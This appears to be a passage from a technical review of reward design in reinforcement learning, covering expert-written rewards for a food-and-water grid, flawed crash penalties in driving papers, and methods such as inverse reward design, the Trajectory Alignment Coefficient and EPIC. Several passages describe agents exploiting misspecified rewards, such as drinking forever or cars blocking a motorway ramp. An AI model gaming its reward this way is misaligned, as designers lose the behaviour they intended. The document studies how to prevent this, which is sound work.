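| 3 steps | 0.73 | 13.7 | 8.5 | 0.62 | 0.5 |
| 9 steps | 0.39 | 17.1 | 6.6 | 0.39 | 0.5 |

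Fetching food earns more reward than staying at the water when the trip takes three steps, but less when it takes nine. Making the nine-step trip is still far better by the task metric, because an agent that keeps making it is fed on about 45 of the 200 steps, while an agent that stays at the water is never fed.

By the same calculation, with the other three numbers unchanged, the most P23 could safely have given for being hungry but not thirsty is about 0.66 when the food is three steps away and about 0.32 when it is nine steps away. P23 gave 0.5, which is safe at three steps but not at nine. Because the safe range shrinks with distance, a reward that fails at long distances can look sound if it is tested only at short ones. In the corridor, by contrast, the bonus needed to prevent looping did not depend on the number of cells.

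### Ranking states and forgetting that rewards add up

To learn how such rewards came about, Booth and colleagues asked the experts to think aloud. They summarized every statement, then grouped the 990 summaries into 212 themes and those into 10 broader ones. Invalid rewards arose mainly because experts treated a reward as a grade for the current state. About 83% of them reasoned roughly that being fed and not thirsty is best and should get 1, being hungry and thirsty is worst and should get −1, and the other states should get something in between.

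One participant, P25, reasoned like this and added that not being thirsty is better than not being hungry. That ranking is understandable, since an agent must quench its thirst before it can eat. But under the resulting reward, [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0], the best policy is to drink forever, because a modest reward at every step adds up to more than a large one the agent rarely gets.

Only 30% of the experts remarked on how rewards accumulate. One of them, P23, observed at some point in the session that with a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, the agent would "rather accumulate positive rewards at the water instead of searching for food". The reward P23 submitted had this flaw. Knowing about the problem in general was not enough for P23 to judge whether 0.5 was too much, which depends on the distance, the chance of thirst and the other three numbers.

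Judging a finished reward by reading it is also hard. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) gave 11 practitioners pairs of rewards for the same grid, taken from the 2023 study or rescaled from it, and asked which would train the better agent. The practitioners could also see 12 recorded episodes, ranked by the task metric. With this information, they chose correctly 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One complained that it was very hard to "just look at the reward function and guess what will happen". When the researchers also supplied a score for how closely each reward's ranking of the 12 episodes matched the task metric's ranking, the practitioners chose correctly 93% of the time. The group was small, but the improvement was large, and the score can be computed without training an agent.

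### Rewards that suit only one learner

A valid reward can still be a poor one to learn from, and how poor may depend on the learner. Booth and colleagues call a reward *overfit* to a particular learner if some other reward does worse with that learner but better on average across a wider range of learners.

They first tested for this without experts. They trained agents on the 5,196 candidate rewards with Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a table of Q-values, and varied the discount factor and the learning rate. For the experts' 107 rewards, all valid in the easy configurations, they used Q-learning and three deep learning algorithms (PPO, A2C and DDQN). They scored every reward by the task metric, summed over all of training and averaged over ten runs.

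If rewards that are good for one learner are good for others too, two learners should rank the rewards in much the same order. Kendall's rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| Learners compared | Rewards | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
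| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |

A correlation of 0.07 means that, ignoring ties, two learners agree on which of two randomly chosen rewards is better about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

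The correlations probably exaggerate the problem somewhat. Each reward had only ten runs, so chance affects the order of rewards that are nearly equal. Changing the discount factor can also make a reward misspecified, as it did in the corridor. And because the score covers all of training, rewards that work eventually but slowly get lower scores.

The largest differences are still real. With the reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], Q-learning agents were fed on about 6 steps per training episode at a discount factor of 0.99 and about 47 at 0.8, averaged over 1,000 new runs. With [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1.0], DDQN agents were fed on about 46 steps on average and A2C agents on almost none. Booth and colleagues had chosen the second reward because its gap was so wide, and in 30 new runs the gap narrowed to about 28 steps for DDQN and 3 for A2C.

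Some of the rewards that worked best across different settings were the task metric itself or a scaled and shifted version of it. Among the 107 rewards, the task metric, [0, 0, 1, 1], was the best for both PPO and A2C. Among the 5,196, the best at a discount factor of 0.99 was [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], which is the task metric multiplied by 0.55 and lowered by 0.05. Because every episode has the same length, this change doesn't alter the best policy. In follow-up runs at discount factors of 0.8 and 0.5, that reward also did at least as well as the rewards that had come first there. At the higher learning rate, however, a reward with a different shape clearly beat it.

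The experts' sessions showed the same pattern. The researchers retrained agents on every reward each expert had tried, using standard versions of PPO, A2C and DDQN. They considered 22 experts who had tried more than one reward and submitted one that was valid in the easiest case. Of these, 15 had discarded a reward that beat their final choice by at least four fed steps per episode, averaged over 5,000 episodes, with at least one of the three algorithms. Participant P20 tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which gave DDQN agents about 28 fed steps per episode, and then submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which gave them about 0.2.

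The 68% figure favours the overfitting explanation, because an expert with several discarded rewards and three algorithms to test them on had many chances to be counted as having discarded a better one. When the researchers compared averages over all three algorithms, 11 of 24 experts (46%) had discarded a clearly better reward. Neither measure shows whether the submitted reward was the best one for the expert's own learner, so some of these cases may be misjudgements rather than overfitting.

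Overfitting also affects research that isn't about reward design. If a reward is tuned with one algorithm, using it to compare that algorithm with another favours the first. Similarly, testing a tuned system with a component removed favours the full system. Booth and colleagues suggest writing two rewards, a fixed one that defines the task and another that anyone may adjust as a setting of the learner.

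### How far the results carry

Booth and colleagues studied one small grid, and they caution that other tasks may turn out differently. Almost all their experts were students, who had an hour and little at stake. Engineers with months to work would test more configurations. But their tasks would involve many more reward terms and usually have no agreed metric to check against, so it isn't clear whether their failure rate would be higher or lower.

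The design of the study may also have encouraged the main mistake. Participants had to enter one number for each of four states in a notebook, and people given four blanks labelled by state will naturally rank the states. Someone who had to write the reward as code might have started with the outcome. The 97% who added shaping had to fill in the same four blanks. However, participants knew the metric, could plot it after every run, and could have copied it into the blanks unchanged.

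The share of invalid rewards also depends on which configurations are counted. If food and water were always on neighbouring corners, 83% of the rewards would be valid. A reward's reliability depends partly on the range of situations it has to cover, and two lines of research start from that observation.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that an agent should treat its reward as evidence of what the designer wants, rather than take it literally. The evidence is good for the situations the designer had in mind when writing the reward and poor for others.

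In one example, a designer expects a robot to encounter dirt paths and grass. The designer rewards it for reaching a target, with a higher reward for crossing dirt than grass. If the robot encounters lava, which the designer never considered, and follows the reward as written, it may drive straight through.

The method assumes that a designer is likely to write a reward to the extent that it leads to good behaviour in the training environment. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights the designer wrote, $w^*$ the weights that express what the designer wants, and $\phi(\xi)$ the measured features of a trajectory $\xi$, such as the number of steps on each terrain. Then

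$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\Big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\big]\Big)$$

The average is over the trajectories an agent would follow in the training environment under the written reward, and β represents how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible $w^*$, given what the designer wrote. The training map has no lava, so the weight on lava doesn't affect behaviour there. The written weight on lava therefore leaves the agent as uncertain about lava as it was at the start.

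The agent then plans cautiously by sampling possible weights and picking the trajectory whose lowest reward across the sample is highest. Some of the sampled weights penalise lava heavily, so the agent drives round it. This worst-case comparison depends on where the zero of each reward is set. The version that worked best measured rewards relative to the behaviour expected in the training environment.

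In simulated maps with 5% lava, the cautious agents entered lava less often than agents that optimized the reward as written. They also did better when the reward relied on a sensor that misidentified a new kind of terrain as the target. Their advantage shrank when the agents first sorted each cell into dirt, grass or target using a classifier trained without examples of lava, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target.

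Suppose the method were applied to P23's reward in Hungry Thirsty, and P23 had only the three-step layout in mind. In that layout, any value below about 0.66 for being hungry but not thirsty leads the agent to fetch food, so 0, 0.3 and 0.5 would be about equally plausible. In the nine-step layout, the agent should stay at the water if the value is 0.5, but fetch food if it is 0 or 0.3. The agent could recognize that the written reward doesn't determine which to do, and could ask.

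Booth and colleagues see their results as support for this approach, since many experts wrote rewards that were right in some configurations and wrong in others. But the results are also evidence against the method's model of the designer, because five of the 30 rewards were invalid even in the easiest layout, and the common error was systematic, not random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out systematic errors. They also point out that a cautious agent avoids everything unfamiliar, including things its designer would have liked, such as a pot of gold. Their experiments used simulated designers, and each inference required solving planning problems, which is slow for large tasks.

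Recent work keeps the idea and changes the machinery. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume only that the written reward has a correlation of $\rho$ with the true one on the states that some existing *reference policy* visits. They train the agent to do well under the worst reward that fits this description. The problem reduces to maximizing

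$$\rho\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r] - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r]^2}$$

Here $\hat r$ is the written reward, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, and $\chi^2$ measures how far the agent's visits to states and actions depart from the reference policy's. If $\rho$ is 1, the penalty disappears and the agent simply maximizes the written reward. The smaller $\rho$ is, the larger the penalty for going where the reference policy doesn't. In five test environments, this method gave better worst-case returns than an earlier one with a simpler penalty for departing from the reference policy. Someone still has to supply the reference policy and choose $\rho$, and the penalty also discourages good states and actions that the reference policy never found.

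Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use human preferences to repair a written reward. They train an agent on the reward, then show a person pairs of trajectories, one from that agent and one from a reference policy, and ask which is better. They use the answers to learn a correction, add it to the reward, and repeat the process. When the reward ranks a pair differently from the person, they favor lowering the reward for the worse trajectory, on the theory that most exploits come from rewarding something too highly.

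The repair method matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from preferences alone, on four tasks whose rewards had known flaws. In one of these tasks, rewarding high average speed leads self-driving cars to block a motorway ramp so that nobody else can merge. However, the preferences came from a program that knew the true reward, and in a task about insulin doses, longer training on the repaired reward eventually made the results worse.

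### Searching for configurations where a reward fails

P23 might have corrected the reward after seeing it fail in the nine-step layout. Jerry He and Anca Dragan built a method for finding such failures during development. It uses the same reasoning as inverse reward design, but asks the designer to resolve the uncertainty.

The program keeps a set of candidate weights, each with a probability, that could be what the designer wants. It then samples possible environments and estimates how much it would learn from the designer's response to each one:

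$$f(M) = H(w) - \mathbb{E}\big[H(w \mid \text{response in } M)\big]$$

$H$ is the entropy of the program's probabilities over the candidates, a measure of how much uncertainty remains about them. The program shows the designer the environment with the highest $f$. The designer revises the reward so that it also works there, the program updates its probabilities, and the cycle repeats.

This formula gives an environment a high score if the plausible candidate rewards lead to different behaviour in it. The current reward is only one of many candidates, so it has a good chance of being wrong there, even though the formula has no term for failure. In Hungry Thirsty, the three-step layout would score low because all values up to 0.66 produce the same behaviour. The nine-step layout would score higher because values above 0.32 produce different behaviour from those below.

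He and Dragan tried the method on a simulated car that has to merge into the left-hand lane. They compared it with choosing scenes at random and with choosing the most crowded scenes. With simulated designers, whose true reward was known, their method led to better driving in scenes held back for testing. The scenes it chose were often not crowded. In one, the car crashed on a nearly empty road with two other vehicles.

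The researchers then ran a study in which 14 robotics experts from their own institution revised rewards over four rounds. There was no true reward to compare with, so they counted violations such as collisions, stopping and leaving the road. The rewards revised with their method led to the fewest violations. In some of the scenes that experts rated as the clearest failures, the car narrowly missed another vehicle but broke none of the seven rules, so a search for broken rules would not have found them.

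The method can only propose environments that the developers can simulate, so it offers no protection against situations they can't simulate. It also assumes that a single set of weights gives the right behaviour everywhere. If the designer has left out a feature that matters, no set of weights will produce the right behaviour, although the designer can add features along the way. The method has to solve a planning problem for every candidate reward in every candidate environment.

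Revising one reward to suit a growing list of environments is also hard for the designer. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) proposed that designers write a separate reward for each environment and have a program infer a common one. He and Dragan cite its finding that writing separate rewards is less of a burden, and their own method works with either approach.

A later method keeps the search but learns the reward from a person's choices instead of having someone write it. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (Tung, Hayes and Roncone, 2025) studies delivery robots that must weigh distance, time and terrain. The program samples several very different sets of weights, works out the best route under each, and picks the pair of routes that would reveal most about the person's priorities. It also alters the map, for example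 by turning grass into gravel, to make the choice more revealing. The person only has to say which route is better. In tests on a 15-by-15 grid and on real street maps, the program learned the weights with fewer questions than earlier methods, and the learned weights carried over better to new maps. Someone still has to list the relevant features beforehand.

Other researchers use the search during training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) concerns agents that receive a correct reward but learn the wrong goal, because the wrong goal and the intended one coincide in most training environments. An adversarial program keeps choosing environments where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return, which exposes the agent to cases where the two goals call for different behavior. This made agents less likely to learn the wrong goal. It would not have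 helped P23, because the program measures the shortfall with the reward it is given, and an agent standing at the water already gets the best possible return under that reward.

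## Checking a reward's preferences before training

A designer can find some flaws in a reward function before training an agent. The function assigns a return to every possible episode, and so ranks them. The designer can describe two episodes, add up the rewards in each, and check whether the better episode gets the higher return.

### A crash against a parked car

Knox and colleagues applied this test to self-driving cars. They collected 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving, including every one they could find from the leading robotics and machine learning venues and some from respected venues on driving. For ten of the papers, they reconstructed the reward function in detail, mostly by writing to the authors. They then compared an episode in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer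 that the car stay parked.

They could score both episodes under nine of the ten rewards, because a collision appears to be impossible in the tenth paper's task. Seven of the nine rewards gave the crash a higher return than the parked car.

One of the seven came with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It gives 1 for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of speed gained. It takes away 2 if the car ends up entirely in the opposite lane, and 0.00002 if a collision wrecks the car. On a 1 km route, a car that reaches 60 km/h and crashes halfway, leaving its lane as it does so, gets

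$$500 + 0.05 \times 60 - 2 - 0.00002 \approx 501$$

The parked car gets 0. Wrecking the car costs as much reward as the agent earns by moving forward a fiftieth of a millimetre.

The table gives the returns for six of the nine rewards.

| Task | Crashes halfway | Stays parked | Arrives safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving across town in CARLA | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Driving through a roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
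| City driving at a target speed set by the program | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| City driving at a target speed set by the agent | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 |
| Turning at a junction | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

The CARLA result would have been worse if Knox and colleagues had included discounting. At 60 km/h the crash comes after 30 seconds, or 300 steps of 0.1 seconds each. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty at that point is reduced to about a twentieth of its size. The crash penalty would have to be just over 500 to rank the parked car first without discounting, and over 3,000 with it.

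All of these estimates rest on assumptions, and a different assumption could change at least one result. In the fourth row, the agent sets its own target speed and loses reward for driving slower than that. Knox and colleagues assumed that the target stays at 60 km/h even while the car is parked. If the agent instead lowered its target almost to zero, the parked car would get about 2,290, more than it would get for arriving. Another of the seven rewards that failed belongs to a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say that real-world safety standards shouldn't apply to it. That leaves five clear failures among the eight rewards meant for ordinary driving, still a poor result for such an easy test.

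A reward can fail this test without making the trained agent crash on purpose. In every row, arriving safely earns more than crashing, partly because a crash ends the episode and forfeits the reward for the rest of the route, so an agent that can always arrive safely has no reason to crash. The wrong order matters when safe arrival is uncertain, as in thick fog, and the car has to choose between a dangerous trip and no trip. An agent trained on such a reward can therefore drive well in easy configurations but recklessly in hard ones.

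### How much risk a reward accepts

The rewards for the junction and the crowd passed the first test, since both give a higher return for staying parked than for crashing. Knox and colleagues therefore asked how likely a crash has to be before each reward favours staying parked.

Let $p$ be the probability that a trip succeeds, and suppose every other trip ends in a crash halfway. Driving and staying parked are equally good under the reward when

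$$G(\text{idle}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

Solving for $p$ gives the *indifference point*:

$$p = \frac{G(\text{idle}) - G(\text{crash})}{G(\text{success}) - G(\text{crash})}$$

If the car succeeds more often than this, driving has the higher average return. To compare the result with human drivers, Knox and colleagues convert it into distance. At the indifference point there are $p/(1-p)$ successful trips for every crash, and the trip that ends in the crash covers half the route, so

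$$\text{km per collision} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p} + 0.5\right) \times \text{route length}$$

Take an invented reward that returns 100 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing, on a 10 km route. Then

$$p = \frac{0-(-50)}{100-(-50)} = \frac{1}{3}$$

Under this reward, driving scores at least as well as doing nothing if the car completes one successful trip for every two crashes. Those three trips cover 10 + 5 + 5 = 20 km and include two collisions, or one every 10 km. No passenger would accept that collision rate, even though the three reward values look sensible and rank a crash clearly below doing nothing.

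For the junction, $p$ is about 0.83, so turning beats waiting as long as fewer than one turn in six ends in a crash. For the crowd, $p$ is about 0.96, a threshold of one crash in 26 trips. Because the routes are about 20 and 40 metres long, the thresholds are 0.11 and 1.02 km per collision. (The survey's appendix prints −515.71 as the return for crashing in the crowd, but the paper's reward formula gives −2,342, and only that value leads to the published 1.02 km.) For the other seven rewards, driving beats parking even if every trip ends in a crash.

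Knox and colleagues compared these figures with police-reported collisions in the United States, where drivers aged 16 to 17 had the highest collision rate. To estimate the rate for drunk drivers of that age, they multiplied it by 37, a published risk multiplier for drivers over the legal alcohol limit. All nine rewards allowed more frequent crashes than this estimate. The strictest, the one for crowds, allowed crashes about 2,000 times as often.

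The comparison is rough, because police reports leave out many minor collisions and a kilometre of junctions or crowds is more dangerous than an average kilometre of road. But these differences seem unlikely to account for a factor of 2,000.

The same method works for any task with a safe default. The designer picks a guaranteed outcome and a gamble that could turn out better or worse. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a video game player can either finish the level with one more action or look for extra points and risk running out of time.

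### Whether a heavy penalty would stop the car from moving

The obvious fix is a larger crash penalty. One collision every 1.02 km is 2,000 times the drunk teenagers' rate, so they must crash about once every 2,000 km. For the invented reward to require driving at least that safe, the designer would have to change the return for a crash from −50 to about −20,000.

The objection is that such a penalty, though it fixes the misspecified reward, may keep an agent from ever learning to drive. Suppose a beginner crashes on half its trips. With the original return of −50 for a crash, it averages +25 per trip, which is better than the 0 it gets for staying parked. With −20,000, it averages about −9,950. Staying parked is then the better choice at its current skill, so the agent stops driving and never improves.

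Knox and colleagues reply that designers can deal with this in other ways, such as starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well. They also point out that no single lenient penalty would be right throughout training, because a crash weight that keeps a beginner moving is too small for a competent driver. The weight would have to rise as the agent improved, but the reward is supposed to define the task, which doesn't change as the agent gets better at it. They suggest setting the true crash weight to reflect a risk level people would accept, then using a temporary form of shaping in which training starts with a small crash weight that gradually rises to the true value.

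The reply is convincing about what the reward should be. Whether an agent would learn to drive under this scheme is an empirical question, which Knox and colleagues list as future work.

### Eight checks and what they found

Both tests are among eight checks that Knox and colleagues propose for any reward function. The table lists all eight with the results for the driving papers.

| Check | Sign of a problem | Result in the driving papers |
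|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a way of acting, with no guarantee that this is harmless | 13 of 19 clearly used shaping |
| Preference order | A worse episode gets a higher return | 7 of 9 |
| Risk tolerance | The indifference point accepts more risk than people would | 9 of 9 |
| Learnable loophole | Trained agents repeatedly do something undesirable that the reward encourages | No blatant cases; one subtle one |
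| Missing attribute | No term measures an outcome that matters | 10 of 10 |
| Redundant attribute | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count |
| Trial and error | The designer adjusted the reward until agents did well | 8 of the 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits the reward, discount factor, end conditions or length of a step | 9 of 10 |

The journal version counts a failure on any of the first five checks as a problem and a failure on any of the last three as a warning. The 2021 version by Knox and colleagues also treated a missing attribute as a warning.

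The shaping terms rewarded behaviour such as staying near the middle of the lane, overtaking, or keeping the steering wheel straight. One penalised having the turn signal on. Another penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely, eight used shaping. None of the eight separated the shaping terms from the true reward, or discussed whether the shaping was of a kind that leaves the best policy unchanged, such as potential-based shaping. Only one discussed a harmful effect, which is the subtle loophole in the table. That paper's racing car failed to take the fastest line through bends, partly because the reward encouraged it to stay in the centre of the track.

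To look for missing attributes, the designer lists the outcomes that matter and checks that each one affects the reward. For driving, Knox and colleagues list progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on the outside world. They judged that all ten rewards they examined left out at least one of these, though they admit the judgement was subjective. If no term measures comfort, for example, a smooth trip and a violently jerky one get the same return, and the agent will choose the jerky one if it is slightly faster.

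Redundant attributes cause the opposite problem by making the reward count one outcome twice. For example, a reward might penalise both collisions and repair costs. Deleting the collision penalty would ignore harm to people, and deleting the repair penalty would ignore wear on the car from careless driving. The solution is to split the collision penalty into harm to people, damage to other objects and damage to the car, then drop the last part because repair costs already include it.

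Even a sensible measure of a single outcome can score two behaviors equally when people strongly prefer one of them. Suppose the reward for progress is the fraction of the route completed. A car that always stops halfway would average 0.5, and so would a car that completes half its trips and never starts the others. Knox and colleagues say they would much rather use the second car for their own commutes, since being left halfway is worse than being left at home.

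Revising a reward by trial and error can fit it to one learner, but Knox and colleagues accept two kinds of revision. A designer may tune shaping terms that are separate from the true reward, and may change the true reward when an agent's behaviour reveals something about what the task requires. They object to redefining the task just because an agent is struggling with it.

Only one of the ten papers stated the full reward function, the discount factor, the end conditions and the length of a time step. Readers need all four to calculate which outcomes earn more reward. Step length matters because, if the function rewards speed at every step, halving the step doubles the total speed reward for a given trip but leaves the crash penalty unchanged.

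This survey is better evidence of how often rewards are flawed than a collection of anecdotes, because Knox and colleagues chose the papers by topic and venue, not because something had gone wrong. But most of the agents drove only in simulators, where a crash does no harm, and a research team may not have intended its reward for a real road. The papers also predate 2021. The results show that capable researchers published rewards without making a comparison that takes a few minutes, but the same teams might have designed rewards that passed it if they had tried.

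### Turning comparisons into a score

One pair of episodes can reveal a flaw but gives little evidence of how good the reward is overall. In 2025, Muslimani and colleagues introduced the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*, which extends the test to many pairs. It is the score that helped practitioners choose between rewards for the food-and-water grid.

To compute it, a person first ranks a set of episodes or says which of two is better for a number of pairs. A program then works out each episode's return under the reward and the discount factor, and ranks the same pairs by return. Let $P$ be the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree and $Q$ the number on which they disagree. Let $X_0$ be the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ the number tied only in the person's judgement. The coefficient is

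$$\sigma = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

This is a form of Kendall's rank correlation, adjusted for ties.

Muslimani and colleagues give the example of a car that gets 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. A gamble with a 90% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of crashing averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The reward therefore ranks arriving first, then the gamble, then parking, then crashing. Most people would rather stay parked than take the gamble. Their ranking agrees with the reward's on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. The indifference point shows the same flaw, since $p$ for these returns is 50/60, or about 0.83, and the reward therefore favors a gamble with a 90% chance of arriving over parking.

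The coefficient doesn't change if the designer multiplies the reward by a positive number. In tasks that never end, potential-based shaping doesn't change it either, provided the episodes in each pair start from the same state or the same distribution of states. Otherwise shaping may add more to one episode's return than to the other's and reverse their order.

A single number also doesn't show which pairs the reward ranks wrongly. Every pair counts equally, so swapping two nearly identical trips lowers the score as much as ranking a crash above a parked car. One group of trials in the 2025 study therefore included a plot showing where the person's ranking and the reward's ranking differed.

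The 11 practitioners chose correctly 95% of the time with both the coefficient and the plot, barely more often than with the coefficient alone. They rated their mental workload on a seven-point scale at 3.19 with neither, 1.96 with the coefficient and 1.83 with both. Average time fell from about 11 minutes to between 5 and 7, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the times excluded the work of ranking the episodes. Three of the 11 made every choice correctly without either aid.

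That study took its ranking from the task metric, whereas a real expert may be inconsistent or unsure. But the number of episodes needn't be large, since scores from 12 episodes on this grid correlated strongly with scores from 1,200.

Choosing between two finished rewards is easier than writing one. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, tested the harder task by having another 11 practitioners tune the weights on eight reward terms for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a craft has to touch down between two flags. The practitioners saw 15 pairs of video clips, along with one of the researchers' preferences for each pair. After every change to the weights, they could all see the returns of both clips in each pair, and six of them also saw the coefficient.

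The researchers then trained agents on each final reward. On average, the agents landed on the pad 63% of the time for participants who had seen the coefficient and 20% for the others, a difference that just reached statistical significance (p = 0.042). The groups were very small. Only five participants had not seen the coefficient, and the reported spread suggests that one of them wrote a reward that nearly always worked and four wrote rewards that almost never did. One more success in that group would have changed the result a good deal.

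Both groups could have made the same comparisons, since the coefficient only counted agreements that participants could have counted themselves. The rewards tuned with the coefficient still fell well short of the reward distributed with Lunar Lander, under which agents landed on the pad every time. Tuning also remained slow, averaging 44 adjustments with the coefficient and 50 without it.

To remove that labour, Muslimani and colleagues had a program tune the weights. The coefficient changes in jumps as pairs switch order, so a program can't improve it by small steps. They therefore replaced the count with a smooth function of the difference in returns, called Soft-TAC. On Lunar Lander, agents trained on rewards learned from 148 pairs landed successfully 70% of the time, similar to what people achieved with the coefficient. In the racing simulator *Gran Turismo 7*, the program learned from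 pairs ranked by lap time and gave progress along the track seven times its default weight. The resulting agents averaged laps of about 271 seconds, compared with 276 under the default reward.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

When a trusted reward already exists, a designer can compare a new one with it directly. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduces a distance for this called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison).

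One argument for checking a reward's preferences before training is that a trained agent's behavior may not reveal the reward's flaws. Suppose people rank three places A, B and C in that order, but a reward ranks them A, C, B. An agent trained on that reward goes to A and appears to have learned the task perfectly. If something later blocks the way to A, the agent goes to C, which people ranked last.

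Comparing the numbers in two reward functions is no better, because rewards with very different numbers can have the same best policy. EPIC therefore starts by converting each reward $R$ to a standard, or *canonical*, form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

The lowercase letters stand for the step being scored, from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$. The capitals are random states and actions, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over them. If the designer has added potential-based shaping to $R$, every potential appears in this formula once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel.

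A task with two states, A and B, shows the cancellation. The original reward is 1 for any step that ends in B. The shaped version adds a potential of 10 at B and 0 at A, with a discount factor of 0.9. Both states are equally likely in the averages.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward | Canonical form of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| A to B | 1 | 10 | 0.5 |
| B to A | 0 | −10 | −0.5 |
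| B to B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The original and shaped rewards lead to the same best policy and have identical canonical forms, but their correlation across the four steps is only 0.71.

EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a chosen set of steps and converts it into a distance:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The EPIC distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposites. It doesn't change under potential-based shaping, multiplication by a positive number or the addition of a constant. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) describes all three changes as preserving the best policy. But adding a constant preserves it only in tasks that never end, the case Gleave and colleagues' theory covers. In a task that ends, such as DoorKey, the distance between two rewards with different best policies can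 be zero if the comparison covers only ordinary steps and not what happens after the goal.

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits the damage from using one reward in place of the other. Let $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ be the best policies for rewards $R_A$ and $R_B$. In a task with finitely many states and actions, the return lost under $R_A$ by following $\pi_B$ is at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D(R_A,R_B)$$

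Here $\lVert R_A\rVert_2$ measures the size of the rewards, and $K$ is large if the chosen steps rarely include those the two policies would take. Unlike a test of a trained agent, this guarantee applies to environments nobody has tried, as long as the chosen steps cover what happens there. But the guarantee is loose. With a discount factor of 0.99, the fraction is at least 1,600 times the size of the rewards, so only a very small distance guarantees much. A large distance doesn't prove that anything will go wrong, because two quite different rewards may lead to the same behaviour in a given environment.

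Another difficulty is that the canonical form pairs states at random, so it may need the reward for a jump that could never happen, such as a robot arm crossing the table in one step. Gleave and colleagues consider this an advantage because the step might be possible in another environment. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues, however, that a reward learned from data gives inaccurate values for steps unlike its training data. Hand-written reward code has a related weakness, because its author probably never considered what it should return for an impossible step.

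Gleave and colleagues found that the distance predicted how well agents would perform after training. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found no such relation for rewards written by language models. On ten robot-arm tasks, these rewards averaged a distance of about 0.2 to 0.3 from the hand-written reference reward distributed with the benchmark, compared with about 0.65 for random rewards. But among the model-written rewards, the correlation between distance and benchmark score was −0.08 on these tasks and +0.08 on four other simulated robot tasks. Repeatedly revising the rewards improved the agents without bringing the rewards closer to the reference.

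The two findings may be compatible, since EPIC can separate a reasonable reward from a random one without being precise enough to rank reasonable rewards. The later study also sampled its steps from policies that already did the task well. This keeps the comparison to relevant states, but it leaves out states that a badly behaved agent would often visit, where two rewards that agree on the sampled steps may disagree.

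The larger obstacle is that EPIC compares two rewards, and a designer starting a new task has only one. It is more useful for checking an edited reward against an original that people already trust.

### Screening rewards on stored successes and failures

Recorded episodes can also help decide which of several draft rewards are worth training on. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) built such a screening step into CARD, a system in which a language model writes and revises reward code (*A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*). The screening would work equally well on code a person wrote.

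CARD trains an agent on the first draft of a reward and stores the episodes, labelled as successes or failures. When the model revises the reward, CARD computes what each stored episode would have earned under the new version. Every success should score higher than every failure, but CARD accepts the reward and trains an agent on it if this holds in more than 80% of comparisons. Otherwise, CARD skips the training and sends the model the percentage and the details of two episodes. CARD doesn't screen the first draft because there are no stored episodes yet.

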